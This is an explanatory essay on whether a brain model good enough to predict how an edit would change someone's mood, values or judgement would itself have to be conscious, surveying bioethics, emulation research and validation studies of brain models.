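# Can a brain model predict the effects of an edit without being conscious?

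## The argument and where it comes from

A brain surrogate is a model that researchers study in place of a human brain. Some surrogates are alive, such as laboratory animals, slices of tissue from surgery, and small clumps of neurons grown from stem cells. Others are computer programs that predict some part of what a brain does. Researchers use surrogates because many of the most informative experiments on a human brain would injure the person. The practice makes moral sense only if the surrogate has less at stake than the person. The argument examined here casts doubt on that condition for experiments that test changes to mood, values or judgement. A surrogate good enough to show what such a change would do might itself be conscious, and the experiment would then need much the same moral scrutiny as one on a person.

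### The anxiety edit

Suppose a woman has had severe anxiety for years and no drug relieves it. A clinic proposes an edit, meaning a deliberate change to the structure or settings of her brain rather than to what she sees and hears. The edit would permanently strengthen inhibition in the amygdala and the insula, two regions involved in fear and in sensing the body's state. Her anxiety should fall. But dread of hurting others also makes people careful, and the clinic cannot rule out that the edit would make her calmer and also more willing to endanger others. It therefore wants to make the edit to a surrogate first.

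Some evidence supports the worry, though not much. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024), Martinez, Chou and colleagues gave 41 healthy volunteers a small dose of the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another, and asked them whether it was permissible to harm one person in order to save several. The volunteers approved of harm by direct contact, such as pushing a stranger, 40.3% of the time on the drug and 33.6% on placebo. Approval of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not rise. In a second experiment with 31 people, the drug raised approval of harm from 39.9% to 48.1% when the question was what the volunteers themselves might do, but barely changed their judgments of what others might do.

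*Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up by an overlapping team, who gave the same dose to 81 volunteers. They found no significant change in sensitivity to injustice, ratings of blame and praise, or a reaction-time test of implicit moral attitudes. The follow-up did not repeat the dilemmas, so it does not refute the earlier result. Still, a modest effect that appears in one task but not in others gives clinicians little guidance, and a permanent edit is a much larger step than a single half-milligram dose.

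### Simulations, emulations and levels of detail

If the clinic's surrogate is a computer model, much depends on whether it is a simulation or an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who drew it in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

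Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model also contains nothing that corresponds to inhibition in the amygdala, so the clinic would have nothing to strengthen when making the anxiety edit.

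Emulations also come in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade models along several dimensions. At the bottom of their scale, a model has random connections, one type of neuron, fixed synapses and no chemical signalling beyond the synapses. At the top, it has a complete and verified wiring diagram, many cell types, connections that grow and die back, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators, the diffuse chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. Nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list rapid testing of psychiatric interventions among clinicians' reasons for wanting emulations, and they explicitly exclude consciousness and ethics from their report's scope.

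A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has experiences, so that there is something it feels like to be that system. Sentience is narrower. *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (Birch and Browning, 2020) defines it as the capacity for feelings with a positive or negative quality, such as pleasure or pain. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake, so others can wrong it. People disagree about how consciousness relates to being a moral patient, but one common view is that consciousness is enough for some moral status, even if it isn't required. The philosopher Karola Kreitmair set out this view in The American Journal of Bioethics' webinar *The Ethics of Human Brain Surrogates Research* (2021). She added that the capacity for consciousness may matter more than whether a being is conscious at a given moment, since killing a person in dreamless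 sleep still wrongs them. On that view, the clinic might still have obligations to an emulation while it is paused.

### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A useful surrogate must respond to an edit as the brain it stands for would respond.
2. Where the edit concerns mood, values or judgement, this takes integration, recurrence and a self-model.
3. A system with these features has a substantial chance of being conscious.
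4. A system with a substantial chance of being conscious is not clearly a non-patient.

Therefore no surrogate is both informative about such edits and clearly not a moral patient.

A system is integrated to the degree that its parts affect one another and it can't be described as a set of separate parts. Recurrence means that later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. A self-model is a system's representation of its own states and traits, which it uses in its processing. The woman's case suggests why someone might think all three are necessary. Her anxiety affects her perception, memory and planning together, it sustains itself over time, and the clinic wants to know, among other things, whether she would still recognise her own standards after the edit.

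No single work appears to state the argument in this form. Its parts come from bioethics, consciousness science, computational neuroscience and writing on brain emulation, and people who accept one part often haven't discussed the others.

The conclusion applies only to edits to mood, values and judgement, so it doesn't cover a surrogate for testing a tremor treatment. It also doesn't imply that good surrogates are moral patients, only that nobody could be confident they are not. Premise 2, however, is a strong claim because it is a claim of necessity. A single surrogate that predicted the woman's changed attitude to risk without integration, recurrence or a self-model would refute it.

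The sections that follow take up the premises in turn:

- *What a model needs to predict the effect of an edit* concerns premise 1, including whether a model still predicts correctly under disturbances that played no part in its calibration.
- *How well brain models now predict changes in mood, values and judgement* gives the present state of the evidence on premises 1 and 2.
- *Whether the features needed for prediction are the ones linked to consciousness* compares the list in premise 2 with the features that scientific theories of consciousness pick out, which is the step from premise 2 to premise 3.
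- *Whether a model can predict a brain without working like one* looks for the counterexample that would defeat premise 2.
- *Whether a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious* concerns premise 3 as it applies to software.
- *What it takes to be clearly not a moral patient* concerns premise 4, and with it proposals for certifying that a system is not a person and for erring on the side of caution.

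### Greely's dilemma

The argument resembles an older one in the ethics of animal research. In *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1975) put a dilemma to experimental psychologists. If the animal is not like us, there is no reason to do the experiment, and if it is like us, we ought not to do to it what would be outrageous to do to a person. But an animal can be like us in some respects and not others. A rat's neurons might take up a drug much as a person's do, which would make the experiment worth doing, even if the rat differs from a person in whatever makes the same experiment outrageous to do to one of us. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule out this possibility for one class of experiment, by tying the similarity that makes a surrogate informative to the similarity that matters morally.

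The modern version grew out of research on living human brain tissue. In *The Ethics of Experimenting with Human Brain Tissue*, a 2018 comment in the journal *Nature*, Farahany, Greely and fifteen other scientists and ethicists discussed brain organoids (clumps of neurons grown from stem cells), slices of living tissue from surgery, and chimeras (animals whose brains contain transplanted human cells). They thought it a remote possibility that the organoids or slices of the day were conscious. The largest organoids had two or three million cells and measured about four millimetres across, while an adult brain has 86 billion neurons. But they observed that a proxy becomes more ethically problematic the closer it gets to a working human brain. Still, they thought that abandoning better surrogates would seem unethical, given the suffering that brain disorders cause and the failure in people of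 most treatments that work in animals.

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford and one of the comment's two lead authors, turned the observation into a dilemma. In a post on *The Neuroethics Blog*, Greely (2018) explained that ethical limits on research with living people push scientists towards surrogates, but as the surrogates improve, the same limits begin to apply to them. Greely (2021), in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, applied the point to four kinds of surrogate: animals with edited genes, chimeras, organoids, and human brain tissue kept alive outside the body. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, highlighted a practical difficulty in Greely's article. An animal can show distress through its body, while an organoid or an isolated brain has almost no way to show anything. The clinic's surrogate can deliver moral judgements, so it could presumably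 also report fear, and the clinic would have to decide whether to believe it.

Other organs do not raise the same trouble. In *Brain Surrogates*, a reply to Greely, the bioethicist Jeantine Lunshof (2021) asked whether anyone would worry about an engineered liver, kidney or pancreas because it worked too well. If anything, a faithful pancreas better justifies any moral harm done in making it. With brains, "the better the function, the bigger the problems". Lunshof's explanation is that people think moral consideration depends on capacities such as feeling pleasure and pain, and regard the nervous system as the basis of those capacities. Even a perfect copy of a pancreas would lack them.

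### Replies to Greely

Lunshof nonetheless thought that the dilemma applied to fewer surrogates than Greely feared, and proposed memory as the test, arguing that consciousness is too ill-defined to serve as a benchmark. Memories leave measurable traces in neurons and synapses. Lunshof calls an organoid that has never sensed anything "empty" because it has no such traces, and a whole brain partly revived after death "full" because it holds the traces of a life. Lunshof also pointed out that an organoid may be highly informative about disorders of the nervous system even though it is nothing like a whole brain. That is a fair objection to any general claim that information and moral risk rise together. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, because a surrogate for the woman's moral judgement would need the habits and values she has acquired, and so would be full by Lunshof's test.

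In *Human Brain Surrogates*, another reply to Greely, Piotrowska doubted that surrogates were anywhere near good enough to cause the problem. Piotrowska limited this doubt to gene-edited animals and chimeras and gave two reasons for it. The first is that the host's body distorts what it is meant to model. When researchers gave mice a variant of the gene FOXP2 that causes a severe speech disorder in people, the mice showed no apparent vocal deficit. Mice lack the muscular control that speech requires, and they call by a kind of whistle, without vibrating their vocal folds.

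The second reason is that experimenters often cannot tell what a change in a rodent's behaviour means. Mice that had lost 90% of the new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, performed normally on standard laboratory tests. A later team found deficits when it watched them build nests, dig and bury objects. An analysis of 1,400 mice found that memory explained only about 13% of the variation in performance in a water maze, a standard test of rodent memory.

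Both reasons count heavily against using a mouse for the anxiety edit, since it is hard to say what mouse behavior would correspond to weighing a risk to strangers. But they don't refute the argument, because a surrogate that distorts the effect of an edit fails premise 1 and so isn't informative in the relevant sense. Piotrowska's examples do undermine confidence that today's living surrogates already present the clinic with a moral obstacle.

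The remaining replies concern what to do while the facts are uncertain. Birch and Browning proposed a deliberately low bar. If an organoid contains a mechanism that any serious theory regards as sufficient for conscious experience in humans, regulators should bring it under the law on animal research. In Britain that would mean ethical review and a weighing of harms against benefits, not a ban. Tomasz Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, objected that writers on the subject usually consider only one of two possible errors. Permitting research on a surrogate that has high moral status allows serious harm, but forbidding research on one that has no such status gives up its social benefits and protects nobody. Żuradzki argued that those who think the first error much worse must justify that view, particularly when the chance of committing it is very small.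 The second error would harm the woman herself, because if the clinic wrongly refuses to use the surrogate, she either goes without the treatment or becomes its first test subject.

Researchers have not settled whether organoids could become conscious. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a 2026 systematic review, lists the question as a core ethical issue.

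### From tissue to software

Greely's dilemma concerns living surrogates, and he has been reluctant to extend it to computer models. The 2018 post mentioned an "in-silico version" as a surrogate that might one day come close enough to consciousness to cause concern. But in the webinar Greely said that a fifth category, electronic simulations of brains, was cut from the 2021 article before publication, partly because he was not sure he believed in it.

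In *A theory of neural emulators*, the neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut (2024) came closer to stating the trade-off for software. Mitelut imagines models that learn only to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from recordings, with no built-in theory of how the brain works, and argues that such models would probably be conscious once they reached high precision. The argument starts from surgery on awake patients, who may feel an emotion or see an image when a surgeon stimulates their brain with an electrode, even though the usual causes are missing. Mitelut infers that an experience depends on which neural states occur and in what order, not on what causes them. A model that generated the right sequence of states could then have the experience too.

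The last step is the weak one. An electrode acts on a living brain, but a program that computes a list of predicted firing rates does not obviously contain the states it predicts. Mitelut's conjecture also fits poorly with premise 2. If he is right, the model's design makes no difference to whether it is conscious, so the features in that premise are irrelevant, and a highly accurate predictor would be a possible moral patient with or without recurrence or a self-model. The same conclusion would then follow from accuracy alone, but most theories of consciousness do not support the conjecture.

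### What testing could do to a conscious surrogate

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine how repeated editing and testing might go for a conscious emulation. Their example is Emma, whom a fictional company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her earliest states are incoherent, and the next ones resemble dreaming or psychosis. She reaches steady, human-like thought only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. Engineers then place her in virtual situations that pit her values against human interests. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They also put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold, and they routinely delete copies of her.

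Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: by creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her and denying her any political voice. They stipulate that the science of their imagined future strongly suggests that a perfect emulation is conscious. Emma's story therefore bears on what would follow if premise 3 were true, but it is not evidence for premise 3.

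The company edits Emma to make her safe, whereas the clinic would edit a surrogate to learn how the edit would affect someone else. Several of the wrongs done to Emma would also be done to the surrogate. To find out whether the edit relieves anxiety, the clinic must first make the unedited surrogate anxious, probably many times. To find out whether the edited surrogate would endanger others, the clinic must let it believe that the others are real, because choices about people it knew to be fictional would reveal little. Each new trial requires a new copy or a reset. If the edit corrupts the surrogate's values, the clinic has done to the surrogate what it feared doing to the woman, so the bad test result is itself a harm to the test subject.

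Emma's makers might claim self-defence, since a powerful emulation with bad values could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reject this defence, partly because the company created the danger. The clinic could not use it at all, because its surrogate threatens nobody. Another possible defence is to give the surrogate enough pleasure to outweigh the distress. Bradley and Saad answer that compensation does not generally cancel a wrong, and that treating one copy well does nothing to repair what happened to another.

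That leaves the benefit to the woman. Animal research also weighs harm to one being against benefit to another, so someone who gave the surrogate the same moral status as a laboratory animal could accept the trial on that basis. The trial is harder to accept if the surrogate has a human capacity for fear, memory and moral judgement, as premises 1 and 2 require. The woman's consent would not obviously cover the surrogate either. In Emma's case, the donors all volunteered eagerly for their scans, but nobody sought consent from Emma.

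## What a model needs to predict the effect of an edit

Under Premise 1, a useful surrogate must respond to an edit as the brain it represents would. Its predictive value for that edit is how accurately it does so. The clinic cannot measure this beforehand, because the woman has not had the edit and there is no real response to compare with the surrogate's. It has to rely on easier tests, so it matters how well success in those tests indicates accuracy for the edit.

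### Forecasts, new stimuli and edits

A brain model can face three different tasks. Forecasting means predicting the next stretch of activity from the last one while nobody interferes. Predicting a response to a new stimulus means predicting how the brain will respond to a sight or sound absent from the model's training data. Predicting the effect of an edit means predicting how the brain will behave after its own workings have changed. In the woman's case, the model would forecast her brain activity at rest, predict her reaction to an unfamiliar angry face, and predict her reaction to the same face after the clinic had strengthened inhibition in her amygdala.

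A model can forecast well and still be wrong about how the system works. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated zebrafish larva that watched moving stripes and whose 36 neural units obeyed exactly known equations. When the researchers removed the visual input from the true equations and forecast from past activity alone, the error was larger than that of a trivial rule that carried recent average activity forward. Without the visual input, activity in the equations dies away, whereas the stripes had kept it going in the simulated fish.

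### Perturbational validity

A foundation model of brain activity is a large network that learns from many people's recordings and then adapts to a new person using a little of that person's data. In *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) note that developers mostly evaluate such models by having them fill in hidden stretches of a recording, forecast the next moments or classify people. They propose a stricter standard for models meant to guide an intervention. A model has perturbational validity if, after limited adaptation to a new individual, it gives the right probabilities for the system's future path, given the system's present state and an input the experimenter controls. The test inputs must not have been used in the adaptation. Validity is relative to the amount of adaptation data, the length of the prediction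 and the range of states and inputs tested.

They tried out the idea on simulated systems that each have a single changing quantity, x, and two stable resting states. Each system follows the equation

dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + σ dW

Here dx is the change in x during a very short time dt. The number a controls how strongly the system resists extreme values of x, c sets how far apart and how stable the two resting states are, and d tilts the system towards one of them. The input u is whatever the experimenter does to the system, and the gain b is how strongly the system responds. The last term adds noise, where dW is a new random jolt at each moment and σ sets its size. The system can be pictured as a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them, where the input tilts the landscape.

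García Alanis and colleagues generated 60 systems for training and 20 for testing, with different values of b, c and d. They trained one neural network on systems left alone (u = 0) and an identical network on systems pushed with random pulses. For each test system, they froze the network and fitted only three numbers describing the new system, using 2 to 100 measurements. They then applied a pulse stronger than any in those measurements, though its strength was within the range used in the original training. For comparison, they fitted an equation of the correct form to each test system from scratch.

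The network trained on pushed systems did best when data were scarce. With two or three measurements, it recovered a landscape with two valleys in 18 of the 20 test systems. The network trained on undisturbed systems did so in 11 or 12, and the equation fitted from scratch did so in none. With about eight measurements, the fitted equation did as well as the network trained on pushed systems. The network trained on undisturbed systems still missed a valley in 3 of the 20 systems after 100 measurements. In the test system that the researchers examined most closely, its predictions hardly changed when they switched the input on.

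Pushing a system both drives it into unusual states and reveals how it responds to inputs. To separate these effects, the researchers trained one network on the unusual states without any inputs, and another on varied inputs applied only in ordinary states. With two measurements per test system, the average error in predicted motion was 3.12 for the network trained only on unusual states and 1.61 for the one trained only on varied inputs, which had the lower error in all five repeat runs. A network trained on both had an error of 0.62.

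García Alanis and colleagues used systems with one dimension, a state they could observe directly and noise of known size. They also gave the networks the exact rate of change at each measured point, so the networks didn't have to estimate it from noisy recordings. Real brains have many interacting quantities, most of them hidden, and they change over time. The researchers therefore present the result as support for a way of evaluating models, not as an estimate of the benefit to expect with patients.

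### Two systems that differ only when pushed

The equation also shows why watching an undisturbed system cannot be enough. If a = c = 1, d = 0 and there is no noise, then without input x stops changing where x³ − x = 0, which happens at −1, 0 and +1. The system rests at −1 or +1, because 0 is the top of the ridge. A steady input moves the resting points to where x³ − x = bu. For negative x, x³ − x is at most 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If bu is larger than that, the lower resting state no longer exists, and the system must move to the upper one.

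Now compare two systems that both start at −1 and differ only in gain.

| | Gain b = 0.2 | Gain b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resting state with no input | −1 | −1 |
| Push bu when u = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Resting state under that push | about −0.95 | about +1.19 |
| Resting state after the input stops | −1 | +1 |

While u = 0, the gain multiplies zero, so it has no effect on anything an observer could record. Passive recordings of any length, with or without noise, would therefore not distinguish the two systems. Yet the same input, if it lasts long enough, barely moves one system and permanently flips the other. Systems with less extreme gains can also respond differently to the same input. The simulated systems had gains between 0.60 and 1.45, and with these values of a, c and d, an input of 0.5 flips every system with a gain above about 0.77.

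The simulation by García Alanis and colleagues contains no data on mood, though they cite proposals that psychiatric disorders involve alternative stable states. As an illustration, −1 could stand for low mood, +1 for normal mood, and the input for a treatment that works for one patient and fails for another.

### From inputs to edits

García Alanis and colleagues tested only inputs, which act on a system through u without changing its equation. The clinic's problem concerns edits, and because an edit changes the equation itself, for instance by altering a, c or d, any conclusion about edits is an inference from their work.

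A model that predicted the effects of steady pushes correctly could also predict the effects of some edits. In the equation, d and bu are added together, so a permanent change in d has exactly the same effect as a steady push. But a change in c reshapes the landscape in a way that no constant push can reproduce.

Suppose that two separate mechanisms contribute to c. In one brain they contribute 0.5 each, and in another they contribute 0.9 and 0.1. In both brains c = 1, so if everything else is the same, the two brains respond identically to every input. Now an edit removes the larger mechanism in the second brain and its counterpart in the first. The value of c falls to 0.5 in the first brain and 0.1 in the second. The push needed to eliminate the lower resting state, originally 0.385, falls to about 0.136 in the first and 0.012 in the second. A very small disturbance would then push the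 second brain out of that state, and the clinic could not have predicted this from experiments with inputs before the edit.

Biological circuits have hidden differences of this kind. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020) reports that the strengths of ion channels and synapses can vary several-fold between circuits that produce nearly identical activity. The circuit that drives a rhythm in the crustacean stomach behaves much the same in every animal under normal conditions, but at extreme temperatures it breaks down differently from one animal to another. The effect of an edit can also depend on conditions. In a computer model in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), removing one potassium current made the circuit's activity irregular at 10°C but left its rhythm almost normal at 25°C. A clinic that tested the edit only on a calm surrogate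 might learn little about how the woman would behave in a crisis.

One remedy is to train models on edits as well as inputs. The nearest existing example is in fruit flies. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), researchers silenced one type of visual neuron at a time in courting males, and used the changes in behaviour to match each unit in a neural network to one type of neuron. The network then predicted which combinations of neurons particular courtship behaviours require. The framework of García Alanis and colleagues could accommodate this approach, since they count drug challenges among possible inputs if researchers define the dose and timing. But there are no previous cases of a permanent edit to the human amygdala to train on. The clinic would have to use milder, temporary interventions, such as single doses of a sedative,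 and extrapolate.

### Why mechanistic detail should help

A model is more likely to extrapolate well to an edit if it contains the parts that the edit changes. Linssen and Koene (2025) use weather forecasting to argue for this in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. A forecaster could predict tomorrow's temperature from a statistical summary of previous days or from a simulation of air currents. The two methods might agree on most days, but Linssen and Koene expect a more detailed mechanistic model to predict better and to work better in situations it wasn't adjusted for.

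A mechanism can stay the same while its surroundings change. If the clinic strengthens inhibition in the amygdala, the affected synapses behave differently, but neurons elsewhere still fire according to the same rules. If a model represents those rules separately, researchers can change one and recompute everything that follows. A statistical model of the woman's recordings captures only the patterns that all the rules produced together, and those patterns may not hold after the edit.

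Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, prove a version of this idea for systems with feedback. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system that predicts how the system would respond to interventions. When some of the system's mechanisms change, modellers can repair the twin by re-estimating those mechanisms, keeping the old descriptions of the others and solving the whole system again. The repaired twin gives the correct distribution of outcomes if the other mechanisms have not changed. This condition may be hard to meet in a brain, because neurons may adjust to stronger inhibition over the following weeks, and the edit would then have altered more than the clinic intended.

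Dadgostari and Nazemi also show what goes wrong when a model leaves out feedback. They ask how boosting one agent affects another when each reduces its activity in response to the other's. A model without the feedback link predicts no effect. The true effect per unit of boost is −0.67 if each agent responds to the other with strength 0.5, and −0.33 if the strength is 0.3. So a model needs to account for feedback, but this doesn't by itself show that the model must contain feedback loops, since a one-line formula gives both numbers.

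The zebrafish study provides a test of Linssen and Koene's expectation. Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model to write and refine thousands of lines of candidate code that predicted a simulated fish's neural activity. They trained the candidates on three patterns of visual motion and kept a fourth for testing. Without a wiring diagram showing which units connect to which, the best models beat the standard forecasting methods on the familiar patterns but failed on the fourth, because they had relied on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied the diagram, the search found models that handled the fourth pattern and closely matched the true signs and strengths of the connections. This supports the claim about mechanisms, but the study tested a new stimulus rather than an edit, and nobody has a perfect wiring diagram of a human brain.

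Extra detail also makes a model harder to fit and run. Each added variable needs data to set its value, and fitting becomes steeply harder as the number of interacting variables grows. Halving the time step of a simulation roughly doubles the computation, but too long a step can make simulated neurons fire in step with one another when real ones would not. Linssen and Koene therefore propose measuring fidelity, the match between an emulation and the original person, with a battery of tests. Some would compare patterns of neural firing, and others would compare memory, language, planning and social skills. The emulation should match the person even where the person scores poorly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Although they assume that whole-brain emulation is feasible, they consider a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

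### The limits of validation

No battery of tests is sufficient, partly because a model can pass demanding tests with the wrong mechanism inside. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, examined this in the best understood model in neuroscience, Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the electrical activity of a nerve fibre. The equations contain three hidden quantities, called gates, that control the flow of ions. Zang and colleagues trained networks on simulated current and voltage alone, then checked whether the networks' internal states corresponded to the gates. In networks with three internal dimensions, the internal states accounted for over 99% of the variation in the gates for familiar kinds of experiment, but only about 38% for new kinds. Networks with six dimensions reached 84%. Even where the match was nearly perfect, the rules by which the internal states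 changed could disagree with the true equations.

Training a model on more interventions helps. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated three mechanisms by which a circuit might reach a decision. These can produce indistinguishable activity when nobody intervenes, but training on data from interventions made it possible to distinguish them, provided that the models were flexible enough to represent all three. In a further simulation, as the number of interventions rose from none to about 600, the models' accuracy in recovering the hidden states rose from near chance to near perfect. The usual measure of success, how well a model reconstructs the recorded activity, was close to its maximum throughout, so it would not have revealed that the models trained on few interventions were wrong. The approach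 also carries over to real recordings to some extent, since it predicted one epilepsy patient's responses to electrical stimulation at an untrained site, though that site was only 3.5 millimetres from a trained one.

Some limits on prediction remain after any finite number of experiments. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that two systems can give the same results in every experiment of a finite set and still differ in what an intervention would do to a particular individual. In a simplified version of their construction, a private factor makes half of all people cautious and the other half reckless. An edit leaves this factor alone in system A but reverses it in system B, so that cautious people become reckless and reckless people become cautious. In both systems, any trial that compares a group of edited people with an unedited group finds half of each group cautious. But the edit makes a cautious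 woman reckless only in system B.

The proof assumes that the experiments never probe the mechanism in question directly, that the intervention changes something that feeds into the mechanism without acting on it directly, and that the mechanism affects the outcome. A reversible trial on the same person could expose the difference if the factor stays fixed, but a permanent edit allows no such trial. Modellers can also rule out system B by assuming that people's ranks never reverse, so that whoever is more cautious without the edit is also more cautious with it, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption as well as on the experiments. Claims about the distribution of outcomes across a group can still be tested. However, for one restricted class of systems with linear relationships and normally distributed noise, Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two systems that give the same results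 in all the experiments performed but respond differently to an intervention that was left out.

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) points out that even unlimited data may not be enough to determine a treatment's effects if unrecorded facts about patients influence both which treatment they receive and how they fare. Taufiq therefore looks for cases in which a digital twin's predictions must be wrong, whatever those facts are. A clinic could use such a method to reject a bad surrogate, but passing the test would not show that a surrogate is accurate.

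### Degrees of usefulness

A surrogate may still be useful despite these limits, because it does not have to be right about everything. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that a set of experiments can answer one question about a system without identifying the whole system. How much a surrogate must get right therefore depends on what the clinic wants to know. The clinic might have at least four kinds of question, each more demanding than the last.

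The easiest thing to predict is the direction of the effect, meaning whether the edit lowers or raises the woman's anxiety. In the two-state example, any model with a positive gain gets the direction right for both systems, even if it has only one equation. An animal might predict the direction just as well.

Predicting the size of the effect requires more than predicting its direction. The two systems move in the same direction, but under the same input one moves by 0.05 and the other by 2.19. To tell which kind of brain the woman has, the clinic must know her gain and how close she is to the threshold, and it can't get either from passive recordings. Small, safe tests could reveal the gain. An input of only 0.1 moves the higher-gain system by about 0.05 and the other by about 0.01, and neither comes close to flipping. But extrapolating from a small push to a large one works only if the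 equation has the right form.

To predict side effects, the surrogate needs to represent whatever the edit might disturb, and the clinic doesn't have a complete list. A model whose only variable is anxiety cannot predict that the edit will make the woman careless about other people, however accurately it predicts her anxiety. Rare harms are also hard to predict. Dadgostari and Nazemi give an example of two random quantities with the same average and spread, one of which exceeds 2 in 2.3% of cases and the other in 5.0%. A surrogate could match the average patient and the typical variation between patients and still understate the risk of a severe reaction by about half.

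The edited person's considered judgement is the hardest effect to predict. It includes how she would weigh a risk to strangers after hearing reasons on both sides, and whether she would endorse the change in herself. To predict it, the surrogate must draw on her memories and standards to respond to arguments that nobody anticipated. The prediction is also hard to check, because a difference between the woman and her edited emulation might not come from the edit. Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation could itself change a person's personality, needs and goals. The clinic could allow for this by comparing the edited emulation with an unedited copy, although the edit might also affect an emulation and a living person differently.

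Even with a perfect prediction, the clinic would have to decide whether to make the edit. If the edit made the woman care less about harming others, she might sincerely approve of it afterwards, and a surrogate that predicted her approval would be correct. To judge whether that approval should count, the clinic would need to know how she reached it and whether she would have accepted her reasons before the edit. Premise 2's requirement of integration, recurrence and a self-model is most plausible for this kind of question, and much less plausible for predicting the direction of an effect.

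## How well brain models now predict changes in mood, values and judgement

Ideally, the clinic would use a model whose prediction of how an edit would change somebody's mood or moral judgement had been compared with the real change, but no such model appears to exist. Other models predict emotional responses in a scanner, the spread of an electrical pulse, a monkey's choice between two pictures, and whether a person with Parkinson's disease will benefit from stimulation. The evidence about values comes mostly from people with brain injuries.

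### A virtual edit to emotional response

The closest published work to the anxiety edit is a computer experiment. Takahashi, Soda and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin Brain*, used data from 228 people, 139 of whom had psychiatric disorders. One network takes in a person's resting connectivity, a table showing how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together while the person rests in a scanner. It uses that table to set every weight in a second, recurrent network. The second network receives what the person saw during a task and predicts, in steps of 80 milliseconds, which button they pressed. It also predicts the functional MRI (fMRI) signal in 20 brain regions, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

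Participants did two tasks, one involving pictures of emotional faces and the other the Stroop task, which measures how well people ignore misleading information. The researchers trained the model on the first half of each person's session and tested it on the second. Its choices agreed with the person's 94% of the time on the faces task and 90% on the Stroop task. But participants got about 97% of the faces trials right, so a rule that always gave the correct answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than the model did.

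Reaction times are a better test because they differ more between people. The correlation between predicted and observed reaction times was 0.90 on the faces task and 0.85 on the Stroop task, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For people the system had never seen, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.42. The clinic could avoid this drop by first recording the woman doing the tasks. But Takahashi and colleagues tested the system only within single sessions, so nobody knows how well it would predict the same person a month later.

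They then simulated a treatment. Across all participants, they found the combination of weights that correlated most closely with how strongly the amygdala responded to faces. They shifted each person's network along that combination and ran the task again. The simulated amygdala response fell in most people, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than two standard deviations. A similar shift along a different combination shortened reaction times.

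Nobody made the corresponding change in a living brain. We can learn little from the average fall in the amygdala response alone, since the researchers chose a direction of shift that was associated with that response. The more interesting prediction, that some people would benefit far more than others, remains untested. Takahashi and colleagues also used the shifted weights to work out which brain connections a treatment would have to alter, but they acknowledge that no current stimulation method can adjust single connections so precisely.

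The researchers also checked whether the two combinations of weights were related to people's symptoms, using 107 clinical measures. The combination for reaction time correlated with a standard test of processing speed (0.42), and this remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The combination for emotional response correlated weakly with the frequency of panic attacks (−0.24) and with how people perceive financial risks (−0.18), but neither correlation remained significant after correction. The correlation with financial risk is the closest the study comes to addressing the clinic's worry that the woman might become careless about danger to others.

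### From virtual pushes to real ones

Other groups perturb a trained model to learn how activity spreads through the brain. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that learn brain dynamics directly from recordings. For one of these models, Luo and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to predict fMRI activity across the brain from the three preceding time steps. They then slightly perturbed one region at a time in the trained network to map how strongly each region influences the others. The map resembled the way electrical pulses spread between regions in patients with implanted electrodes. However, the network predicts only brain activity and does not connect it with moods or choices.

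In *Precision non-invasive brain stimulation*, Karimi, Steiner and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed kind of model for stimulation through the scalp. Their pipeline uses a person's MRI scans to calculate how current passes through up to 40 types of tissue in the head. It then simulates the response of connected populations of neurons and the resulting EEG, the electrical signal that electrodes on the scalp pick up. In a trial run, simulated alternating current shifted the EEG rhythms as the researchers expected. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used whole-brain models to choose settings for such stimulation that would move a diseased brain towards a healthier state.

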